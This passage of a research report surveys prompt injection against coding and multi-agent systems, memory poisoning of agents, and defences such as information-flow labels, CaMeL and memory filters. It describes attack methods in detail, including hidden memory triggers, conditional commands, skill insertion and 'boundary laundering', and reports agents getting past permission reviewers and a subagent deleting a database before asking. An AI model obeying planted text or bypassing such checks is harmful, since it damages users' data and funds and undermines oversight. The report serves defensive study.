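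| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

"13 of 13" means that at least one attempt worked for every objective. On Claude Code, the 13 successes took about 41 attempts, a success rate of 31.7%. If attempts are independent, an attack with that rate has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.683¹⁰) of working at least once in ten attempts, so it can score 13 of 13 even if about two-thirds of its attempts fail.

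The count of objectives shows that none of the harnesses reliably ruled out any of these harms. The per-attempt success rate is closer to the risk for one user who opens a hostile repository once, although it rests on few attempts. An attacker whose repository attracts a thousand users gets a thousand attempts, so a success rate of 31.7% offers little protection overall. The rates also aren't a fair comparison of the models, because the team used a less direct approach on Claude Code, which was more resistant to instructions to delegate.

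In most of the failed attempts, the main agent did not delegate, so the text never reached a subagent as a user message. When the text did reach a subagent this way, the attack succeeded in at least 96% of cases on every harness in the table. In one case, a Claude Code subagent deleted the application's database and only then warned the user and asked whether the deletion was intended.

The attacks through installed subagents had two stages. The first, installation, succeeded in 46.2% to 100% of attempts, depending on the harness. In the second stage, when the subagent's system prompt stated the harmful code openly, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives on OpenCode and none on Claude Code. When the prompt only referred to a separate file containing the code, they achieved all 13 on every harness and succeeded in 65% to 100% of attempts.

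The team also tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and persistent goals in Codex. Attacks achieved all 13 objectives through each of these four routes, but the study gives no per-attempt success rates for them. The attacks also got past the automatic permission reviewers that three of the harnesses offer.

All of these results come from one small application, and a larger project might give the agent more reasons to delegate or to be careful. The team did not test any fixes, so it is unknown whether keeping delegated text at the tool level would stop the attacks, or how much ordinary delegation it would break.

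### Has the user authorised the setup guide?

A developer could object that the agents in these tests did what the user wanted. The user asked for a working application, and the repository explained how to set it up. If a user tells an agent to follow the setup guide, the guide's steps become part of the request. OpenAI's published rules allow users to give a file authority in this way. On this view, a subagent is right to treat those steps as the user's instructions.

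The objection is correct for most steps in most guides. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that users often give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to find the rest as it works. A harness that ignored every instruction in a file could not set up much software.

But permission to follow a guide covers only steps that serve the setup. Siu and colleagues check the authority of a source and the purpose of an action separately, and an action has to pass both checks. When the user names the guide, its steps pass the first check. Installing a library the application needs also passes the second, but sending the user's secret keys to a stranger does not.

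Honest guides also tell people to download and run programs, install certificates or reset a database, so the type of action alone doesn't show whether the user would accept it. An agent can reasonably carry out a step that a person would expect when setting up this particular application, but it should ask about a step that is surprising or hard to undo.

A guide also can't consent for the user. If a file states that the user accepts a risk, that is only a claim by whoever wrote the file, but it looks like the user's own approval once the harness has turned it into a user message. Permission to set up an application today doesn't cover a scheduled task or a new subagent that will still be running next month, unless the user asked for one.

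To apply these limits, the model or the harness has to identify which words came from the guide. When a web page loads new code, the browser can usually trace the code to its address and run it with restricted permissions. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents lack a dependable equivalent of either protection. So even when a user has authorised a guide, losing the record of its origin removes the information needed to keep the guide within that authority.

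### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control keeps the record of where data came from separate from the text. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along when it uses the data, and checks the label before a sensitive action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. In its simplest form, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label:

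T ⊔ U = U

The sign "⊔" means "combined with". A second label records who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

FIDES stores untrusted data, such as a web page, in a variable, because adding it to the agent's context would make everything the agent did afterwards count as untrusted. The planning model receives the variable's name but not its contents, and it can pass the name to a tool. If a task requires reading the contents, FIDES can give them to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools.

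CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a stricter version of this separation. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes its parts. In the purchasing system, they would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program: fetch the supplier's page, find the price, pay the supplier.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the page and stores it with a label that records its source and its permitted readers.
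3. A quarantined model extracts the price. The interpreter stores the answer with a label that still shows the supplier's page as a source.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels and either allows or denies the tool call.

As in the front-door attack on CaMeL, the supplier's text can't add a step to the program, but it can supply a false value, in this case a price of €900. The payment goes through unless a policy requires the manager's approval for amounts taken from a supplier's page.

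### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL was designed for one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a group of agents is not safe even if each of them runs CaMeL.

The researchers' test system had a main agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, all using GPT-5.2. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the main agent kept the database text in variables, and it did not change their plans. The main agent's program then inserted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its message to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

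Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". It is the same failure that He and colleagues found in coding agents, because the receiving agent treats the whole message as its user's words. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each delegated task two channels. One carries the instruction, which may not depend on any tool result. The other carries labelled values, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The interpreter enforces this separation, so it does not depend on the sending model behaving correctly.

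The team tested five models on a benchmark with 949 attack cases for each model and set-up. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though the team warns that attackers who adapt to a model may do better. The results support the claim that the two channels close a known gap more strongly than the claim that they make the newest models much safer.

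The guarantee applies only to systems in which each agent takes tasks from a single parent. It does not yet cover shared memory or agents that message each other as equals. The current interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies between values, so a value that depends on untrusted data may keep a trusted label.

### What labels cost in completed tasks

FIDES stopped every prompt injection in its AgentDojo tests when its policies were switched on. An ordinary agent without policies allowed 152 attacks to succeed. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when it wasn't under attack, using GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

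| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables allowed some of the tasks blocked by the policies to be completed. It did not help with travel tasks, where the policies had blocked little and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

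Many of the banking failures were by design. The user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocked the payment or account change because the file was untrusted. As in the setup-guide problem, the label correctly showed that the instruction came from a file, but the policy could not account for the user having authorised that file for a particular purpose.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to complete together, and found that running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels of multi-CaMeL lowered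 the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Most of these failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before it received any data. The agent could not add a step if a search result showed that one was needed. The team also ran these tests without any policies on the data itself, so a system that checked the source of a payment would probably complete even fewer tasks.

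A more flexible design may reduce the loss. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes ELBA, a system in which a subagent can keep using tools after reading untrusted text, as long as the labels permit each call. With policies enforced, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. The comparison used only the 21 user tasks in AgentDojo's Slack section, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

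### What happens when a model paraphrases

Suppose the research agent reads three suppliers' pages and a note from the manager, then writes one paragraph in its own words. A search for phrases from the pages would find nothing, but FIDES gives the paragraph the combined labels of everything the model read, so it is untrusted however the model worded it. *SPA* (2026), a design that keeps labels from one user request to the next, applies the same rule so that an attacker cannot make hostile text count as trusted by having a model rewrite it.

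For now, a system has to assume that a language model's output carries every label attached to its input. This rule is safe but imprecise, because the manager's own words in the paragraph are also treated as untrusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes finer tracking through a language model as an open challenge.

A coding harness could use the same rule to prevent instruction privilege escalation. It would present a delegated task no higher than the lowest origin level among the texts that the main agent had read:

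Pₕ(task) ≤ min P(input)

But a main agent has usually read a file before it delegates a task. Nearly every task would then reach the subagent at the tool level, where text has no authority by default, so the subagent would have no instruction to follow.

Security researchers call this build-up of restrictions label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in networks of agents, without running any language model. The simulation measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had been exposed to it. In systems of five working agents with 20 tool calls, four of which introduced sensitive data, that share was about five percentage points higher in a layout with one central agent than in an ideal layout. The purchasing system has a similar layout, since most of its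 messages go through the main agent.

Linking agents directly reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, though more links also mean more to monitor. Even the ideal layout did not prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax labels.

Another approach is to work out which inputs influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's logs after it has finished. It first checks whether a later tool call repeats the meaning of an untrusted text, even in different words. If it finds no match, it tests whether the agent would have made the same call without that text. The second test can catch a web page that changes which tool the agent uses but leaves none of its words in the call.

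On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a FIDES-style system. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. Cai and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint was built to find, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The two systems also serve different purposes, since FIDES can block a payment while NeuroTaint can only help an investigator explain it afterwards.

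FIDES also offers a limited way to relax a label. The quarantined model can be restricted to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A single yes or no cannot contain a hostile instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it, although the answer can still be false. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their AgentDojo tests. It would also do little to protect the supplier's deposit, because a field restricted to numbers would keep out instructions but still allow 900 in place of 400.

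## Memory that carries outside text into later sessions

A label such as "untrusted" protects the purchasing company only while the system keeps it attached to the data. The research agent writes notes on suppliers into the shared memory (arrow 11), and other agents read them days later. If the memory keeps a note but not its source, an agent in a later session can't tell a supplier's claim from the manager's decision. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) write that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

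### What counts as agent memory

Agent memory is information that the harness keeps from one session and can put into the context of a later one. It differs from three other places where an agent finds information:

- The current context lasts for one session, and compaction may shorten it before then.
- A document index is a searchable collection, such as a company's manuals, that people or software load for the agent to consult.
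- The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay the same while the agent works.

An attacker can change an agent's memory just by putting text where the agent will read it, because the agent or its memory software writes the memory entries. Changing a document index requires getting a document into the collection, and changing the model's weights requires interfering with training.

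Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds preferences, policies and other facts. Experience memory records the agent's actions and their results. Procedural memory holds steps the agent can reuse, often called skills. A hostile skill can do more damage than a hostile fact because the agent carries out its steps directly. Instruction and configuration files also persist across sessions, but the harness loads them as rules, so direct edits to them are a separate problem.

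Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store false or hostile content that influences it in later sessions. A single poisoned entry can affect many sessions, whereas an ordinary prompt injection works only while its text is in the agent's context.

### An update after each session, a retrieval before the next

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, reduce memory to two operations. After session t, the memory system updates what it holds:

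Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, it retrieves what seems relevant to the user's new request:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, and τₜ is the full record of that session, including every tool result. U is the update, which may extract facts, summarise or merge entries. In the second line, xₜ is the user's request, ρ is the retrieval method, and cₜ is the text it returns. The harness adds cₜ to the request before the model starts work. Some agents write to memory during a session, but the order of events is otherwise the same.

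Because τₜ includes tool results, a web page can influence the memory update even if the user never mentions the page. Retrieval uses only the memory and the new request, so the attacker doesn't have to be present during retrieval.

Suppose an intruder edits a supplier's page to say that the company has approved a new bank account, which is really the intruder's, for the supplier's invoices.

1. On Monday, the manager asks for paper prices, and the research agent fetches the page (arrow 5).
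2. The research agent saves a note on the supplier that includes the approved account (arrow 11). Nobody makes a payment that day.
3. A week later, the manager approves a €400 order from the same supplier, and the main agent sends the payments agent a task (arrow 7).
4. The payments agent looks up the supplier's payment details in the shared memory and receives the new account (arrow 15).
5. It orders the bank to send €400 to that account (arrow 9).

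The manager approved this supplier and this amount, so limiting the approval to one payee and €400 would not have stopped the payment unless the approval also specified the account number.

The attack had to pass three stages: the memory system had to write the claim, retrieve it for the later task, and return it to an agent that used it. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities, where "|" means "given that":

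P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

If each of the three stages had a 90% chance of working, the whole attack would work about 73% of the time. It could fail if the research agent left the claim out of its note, the lookup returned an older note, or the payments agent noticed that the account had changed and asked about it.

Studies of memory poisoning name these stages inconsistently. Yang and colleagues count a "retrieval success" when the memory system returns the hostile text, while Dash and colleagues also require the text to change what the agent does.

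### How outside text gets into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what determines the stored text.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction itself |
| System prompt policy | Content that seems to match a standing rule, such as "save important information" | The model's judgement |
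| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience to procedure | A new workflow, a recovered error or a correction from the user | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

They trace attacks on these channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can treat data as instructions and can't reliably identify the source of a piece of text. Two more are in the prompts. The rule for saving information is often vague, and compaction prompts rarely include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

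The remaining five weaknesses are in the system's design. Nothing checks an entry between the agent's decision to save it and the write. Text from all sources shares one context. An attacker can trigger compaction by supplying a long text. Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it. Some agents also revise their own skills and treat any step that ran without an error as sound. Each use of a skill can therefore embed a hostile step more deeply.

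The study groups attacks into six classes and tests them on OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, and Hermes, an agent that can also write its own skills. Both ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "used" is the share of stored entries that changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used |
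|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition | The same claim several times, so that compaction keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | A claim that fits the rule for saving information | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
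| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill insertion | A task whose steps include a hostile one | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |

OpenClaw has no score for skill insertion because it doesn't turn experience into skills. Multiplying the two rates for each class and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves information more readily and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters.

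Hermes also places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry. Text that entered Hermes as a tool result can therefore return at system level, the same rise in privilege that He and colleagues found with installed subagents. These features help Hermes remember more for its user, but they also make it easier to poison.

These rates come from a single model. In the tests with web pages, email and Slack, the agent received the hostile text in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat the block as untrusted. A real harness might not take these precautions.

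### From direct access to an ordinary email

The first attacks on agent memory required more access than an outsider would normally have. AgentPoison, from 2024, showed that a few poisoned entries could take over an agent's actions, but it assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. MINJA, from 2025, needed no such access, because its attacker talked to the agent as a user and led it to save hostile records. The attack can affect another user only if the attacker's conversations enter a memory that the victim's agent also reads.

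Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also object in *MemPoison* that these attacks assume that memory stores text unchanged, whereas many current systems extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them. An attack that depends on exact wording may not work after that step. MINJA also needed a separate hostile text for each question the attacker wanted to influence.

Their own attack plants a hidden trigger, a phrase that brings back the hostile entry when it appears in a later request. It has three parts:

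1. It joins the trigger and the hostile claim in one statement, so that the memory software is more likely to save them together.
2. It makes the trigger look like a name, because models tend to keep names when they rewrite text.
3. It tunes the trigger so that requests containing it match the hostile entry closely and ordinary requests don't.

Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 95% in their tests. The attack works only if the trigger reaches a later request, for example through another document that the user asks the agent to read.

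Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attacker who could only send emails and calendar invitations. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The team ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory designs and four models. The agents stored the hostile content in about 98% of runs and acted on it in about 60%.

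Three of the five designs resisted a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo almost every time, but this didn't protect them from a false contact detail. ExpeL, which stores past attempts as examples, followed the standard injection in 92% of runs but followed poisoned memories least often, at rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think ExpeL's model treats a memory as an example to consider rather than an established fact.

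The attack by Torres and colleagues did much worse in a harder test. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks on 12 combinations of agent and memory software. Each memory already held 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. The Torres attack got its claim into memory in 41.8% of cases and changed the agent's behaviour in 32.0%. A version of MINJA adapted to use only outside content reached 58.3% and 48.2%.

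Zang and colleagues' own attack, PipePoison, did best, with 76.1% written to memory and 73.4% used. Without any attack, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases. PipePoison runs a candidate text through copies of several memory systems on the attacker's own computer, finds the stage where it fails, and revises it. Each revision has to account for all three stages together. When the text of four earlier attacks was changed to improve retrieval, the share that survived writing fell from 59.4% to 47.3%.

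The gap between 60% and 32% for one attack shows how much these rates depend on the set-up, so neither number is a good estimate of a particular company's risk. But both studies show that an attacker with no access to an agent or its memory can still change what the agent does later.

### Sleeper memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured writing, retrieval and use separately. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the stored claim has no effect until a relevant request retrieves it. They made 700 test cases by combining hostile goals with ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code. The attacker used one reusable template for all of them.

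When the model chose what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs or preferred style of conversation, and Kimi-K2.6 stored 95.0%. Memories meant to change an agent's actions were harder to plant. The table shows the results for these memories when later tasks were on a related subject.

| Model | Written by the model | Written by separate memory software | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
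|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

The later stages used a shared set of poisoned memories so that models that had stored few could still be compared with the rest. Multiplying 46.5%, 96% and 79% gives a rough estimate of 35% for the whole attack on GPT-5.5 with separate memory software. The same calculation gives about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pulipaka and colleagues' own end-to-end rates for these tasks range from 3.0% to 66.0%.

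Claude's protection came almost entirely from refusing to save false memories, since it acted on 60% of those already in its context. Moving an existing memory to a safer model would therefore leave much of the risk in place. The harness also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when it used the document layout and memory tools of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant.

When a later task was unrelated to the hostile entry, the memory software retrieved the entry only 13% to 18% of the time, and the agents used 6% to 17% of the entries placed in their context. The attack is harder to notice because the agent behaves normally on most other work.

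The team also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The team chose these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the results show that the problem exists in commercial products but not how common it is.

### How long a poisoned entry lasts

MemoryDojo follows one hostile text through a series of ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues added the text to a tool result in the first session and did not alter any later session. Their main test used 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions each on five open-source memory systems. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, using hostile text that another model had repeatedly revised for each memory system.

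| Memory system | Written | Retrieved, share of later sessions | Attacker's aim met, share of later tasks | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 44.01% | 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 100.00% | 30.61% | 9.31% | 30.11% |
| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 46.26% | 50.54% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 21.02% | 39.78% |
| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 29.76% | 66.67% |

Graphiti stored the outside text every time, but that text affected fewer later tasks than in any other system. Graphiti keeps whole episodes, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the hostile part. Mem0 was the hardest to get the text into, possibly because it extracts facts from a session instead of saving the whole record. The way a memory system searches and rewrites text can protect the agent even if it wasn't designed as a defence.

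A poisoned entry can also spread to new entries. If an agent retrieves the false bank account and pays an invoice to it, the memory system may save a note about that payment. In A-MEM, the original entries were the only source of the hostile text in 37% of the sessions where it appeared. The rest involved newer entries, so deleting only the original entries would leave copies behind.

The effect usually weakened as the stored text aged and other memories competed with it. In a second test, with up to 60 sessions from mixed fields, the attack faded over time in four systems, but in Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps a core memory permanently in the context.

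The result for Letta reversed when the team first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The hostile text then appeared in only 7.94% of later sessions and never changed what the agent did. The attacker still succeeded against Memora at least once in 45.16% of series, but in only 5.32% of later tasks. A short test on an empty memory could therefore give the wrong ranking of these products for a company that has used them for a year.

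### Why a check of each step can miss the attack

In the bank account example, Monday's log records that the research agent read a page and saved a note. The next week's log records that the payments agent paid an approved supplier, using an account number from the company's own memory. Each event is ordinary on its own, so a reviewer can see the attack only by connecting the account number in the payment to the page it came from.

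With the revised texts in MemoryDojo, a test that ended after the session where the agent first read the text would have missed most of the series in which the attack succeeded. Agents using Graphiti did what the attacker wanted in that first session in only 4.30% of series, but did so in a later session in 30.11%. For Mem0, the rates were 9.68% and 39.78%. The later rates cover many sessions, so the agents had many more chances to fail.

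In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary. The pair examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks of four kinds: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Checks that looked only at individual steps could miss backdoor and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. Because the attacks were simulated, the study doesn't show how often they occur in real use.

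A check that covers several sessions needs records from all of them. For a payment, it would need a record of each note the agent retrieved, the session that created the note, and the sources the agent had read when the note was written. The daily log of tool calls doesn't show how these are linked unless the memory system saves that information.

### Detectors and warnings to the model

Many companies already scan incoming text for prompt injections. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences on poisoned texts. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to screen text, caught 67.67% of them and flagged 1.00% of harmless texts. The other three caught between 23.00% and 52.33%, and two of them flagged about half of the harmless texts.

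The detectors did worst on texts that contained no command. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts, precedents or workflows. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection rate for the less obvious kind from 18.34% to 46.66%, still less than half.

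Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, caught 85% of their attacks when the emails contained orders and 6% when they contained false statements or polite requests.

Another approach is to tell the agent's model not to save memories from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to improve the wording of this rule automatically, but how well the improved rule worked depended heavily on the model. Kimi-K2.6 stored 6.2% of false memories about preferences and behaviour, and 64.6% once the attacker had adapted the text to the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case. The models still saved information when users directly asked them to.

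### Checks before writing and before use

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry to check entries twice: before the agent saves them and again when the memory returns them. It has three levels of strictness for saving. At the middle level, a model scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 for future use, trustworthiness, type and origin, and ordinary code combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trustworthiness

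vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry saves a memory entry if its usefulness score is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction from such an email therefore has a vulnerability score of 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it.

The false bank account is harder to block. If the model classes it as contact information, its type score is 0.1, and its vulnerability can't exceed 0.1 whoever sent it. If the model also rates it as essential for future work, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with zero trust. With those scores, AM-Sentry would save it. This may help explain why, on the GPT and Gemini models, the middle level still admitted at least 70% of attacks written as facts or polite requests.

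The strictest level uses seven questions, one of which is whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, and rejects the entry if the answer is yes. It reduced the share of hostile entries saved to an average of 15% for three larger models, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B still saved 77%. When the second check was also on, the average share of attacks that worked end to end fell below 12% for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama.

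The strictest level and the second check each made the agents only slightly less useful, lowering their answers' F1 scores by 0.01 to 0.04 on a simulated working week with the memory system A-MEM. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, and Kimi's results above show how much that knowledge can matter.

### Source labels, quarantine, confirmation and expiry

Zang and colleagues tested changes to how an agent manages its memory. Without these changes, PipePoison altered the agent's behaviour in 67% to 73% of cases in the four set-ups used for this test.

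| Change to memory | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Label entries from tools as untrusted and give them less weight | 51–56% |
| Find entries that disagree and merge them | 41–48% |
| Give older entries less weight, after 100 sessions on related subjects | 49–59% |
| Give older entries less weight, after 100 sessions on unrelated subjects | 57–66% |

Source labels barely changed which entries the agents retrieved. They lowered the attack success rate because the agents relied less on the entries they saw, but the model still decided whether to act on an entry. In a stricter system, the harness would refuse any payment to an account whose label shows an outside source. But most suppliers' account numbers come from the suppliers themselves, so the company would have to verify each one before its first payment. The tests did not measure whether the labels made the agents worse at their ordinary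 work.

Quarantine would keep an untrusted entry separate until someone checked it. In the purchasing system, the research agent could still read a supplier's claim about its account, but the payments agent could not. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking sources so that a system can quarantine entries, but they didn't test this.

User confirmation would let a person approve or reject each write to memory. Dash and colleagues, Torres and colleagues and Zang and colleagues tested only automatic defences, so their results don't show how many false entries users would catch. In Dash and colleagues' study, conditional commands took effect when the user gave a common reply such as "yes". A useful confirmation request would therefore come from the harness, so that a reply meant for another question couldn't count as approval, and it would show the exact entry and its source. The manager would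 soon tire of confirming every note, but might not mind confirming only new payment details.

Expiry removes an entry after a set time. Zang and colleagues tested a milder form, which only moved older entries down the ranking, and it worked better when newer entries covered the same subject. Expiry would also remove a user's lasting preferences, and it would fail if the memory system dated each copy from the day the copy was written. A note on the first payment to the false account would then remain after the original claim had expired. To prevent this, each copy would have to keep the date of its oldest source.

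### A true fact stored for a harmful purpose

Suppose a paper supplier's website truthfully states that a rival delivered an order two weeks late in March, but doesn't mention that the supplier has also delivered late. The research agent saves the statement to memory. For the next year, whenever the manager asks where to buy paper, the memory returns the statement and the main agent recommends the supplier that published it.

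The entry would pass a fact-check, and a prompt injection detector would find no command in it. AM-Sentry's middle level gives facts a type score of zero, so the entry's vulnerability score would also be zero. Merging conflicting entries would not change this one, since no other entry contradicts it. If the harness asked the manager to confirm the fact, the manager would probably do so, because the fact is true.

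This arguably isn't an attack, since the company wants to know about late deliveries and salespeople have always told customers about their competitors' failures. But a manager who hears this from a salesperson knows who is speaking and can discount it. The manager can't do that if the agent's recommendation leaves out the source. Showing the source and date beside the recommendation would let the manager judge the claim, and making the memory expire would stop a single late delivery from counting for years. Even with both measures, the agent would still have to look for the other supplier's late deliveries.

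True entries can also become dangerous in combination. One note might record that the manager is on leave for two weeks, and another that a deputy may approve urgent orders during that time. An attacker who knew both facts could send an urgent order in the deputy's name, and the agent would find support for it in its memory. Yang and colleagues describe a similar result from another paper called *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, filters that checked entries before the agent stored them admitted some that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them.

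A filter that examines one entry at a time can't account for which other entries the agent will retrieve with it. The harness can still check the payment. A stored note that the deputy may approve orders is evidence about the company's rules, but it isn't the deputy's approval of this order. If the payments agent requires the deputy to approve the order through their own login, the two notes aren't enough to release the money. The harness has no such check for the late delivery, because the agent needs no permission to recommend one supplier over another.

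## Goals, schedules and instruction files that change while the agent runs

An entry in the purchasing system's daily schedule starts a task by itself, because the harness gives it to the main agent as that morning's work (arrow 16), whereas a false note in the shared memory has no effect until some task retrieves it. The main agent can also write to the schedule (arrow 17), so a supplier's text that influences the agent on Monday can lead it to add an entry that the harness assigns to it on Tuesday.

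### Four kinds of goal state

Goal state is stored text or settings that determine what an agent pursues next. The table describes the usual arrangement for each of four kinds, though harnesses differ.

| Kind | Example | Who may write it | When the harness reads it back | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | Compare three suppliers, then order | The agent | On every call to the model, as part of the context | Until compaction or the end of the session |
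| Persistent goal | Keep at least 20 boxes of paper in stock | The user, and in some harnesses the agent | On every turn | Until the agent meets it or someone drops it |
| Scheduled task | Check toner prices every Friday | The user or the agent | At the set time | For one run, or until someone deletes it |
| Standing instructions and configuration | Ask before any order above €500 | The user, the developer or a project's authors, and often the agent | Usually at the start of a session | Until someone edits the file |

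Who may write a persistent goal varies even between similar products: Codex lets the agent store one, and Qwen Code doesn't.

Instructions and configuration are often stored in the same folder, but they work differently. The model reads an instruction such as "ask before any order above €500" and may or may not follow it. The harness applies a configuration setting without the model's involvement. A setting can therefore take effect even if the model would have refused to do the same thing.

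### Replaced, drifted or revised

Suppose the purchasing manager tells the main agent to restock paper from the cheapest supplier and to ask before any order above €500. A month later, the stored goal tells the agent to restock paper from Supplier B and doesn't mention the €500 limit. There are three ways this could have happened:

- The manager came to prefer Supplier B and lifted the limit. The user has revised the goal.
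- Text on Supplier B's website led the agent to rewrite the goal. An attacker has replaced it.
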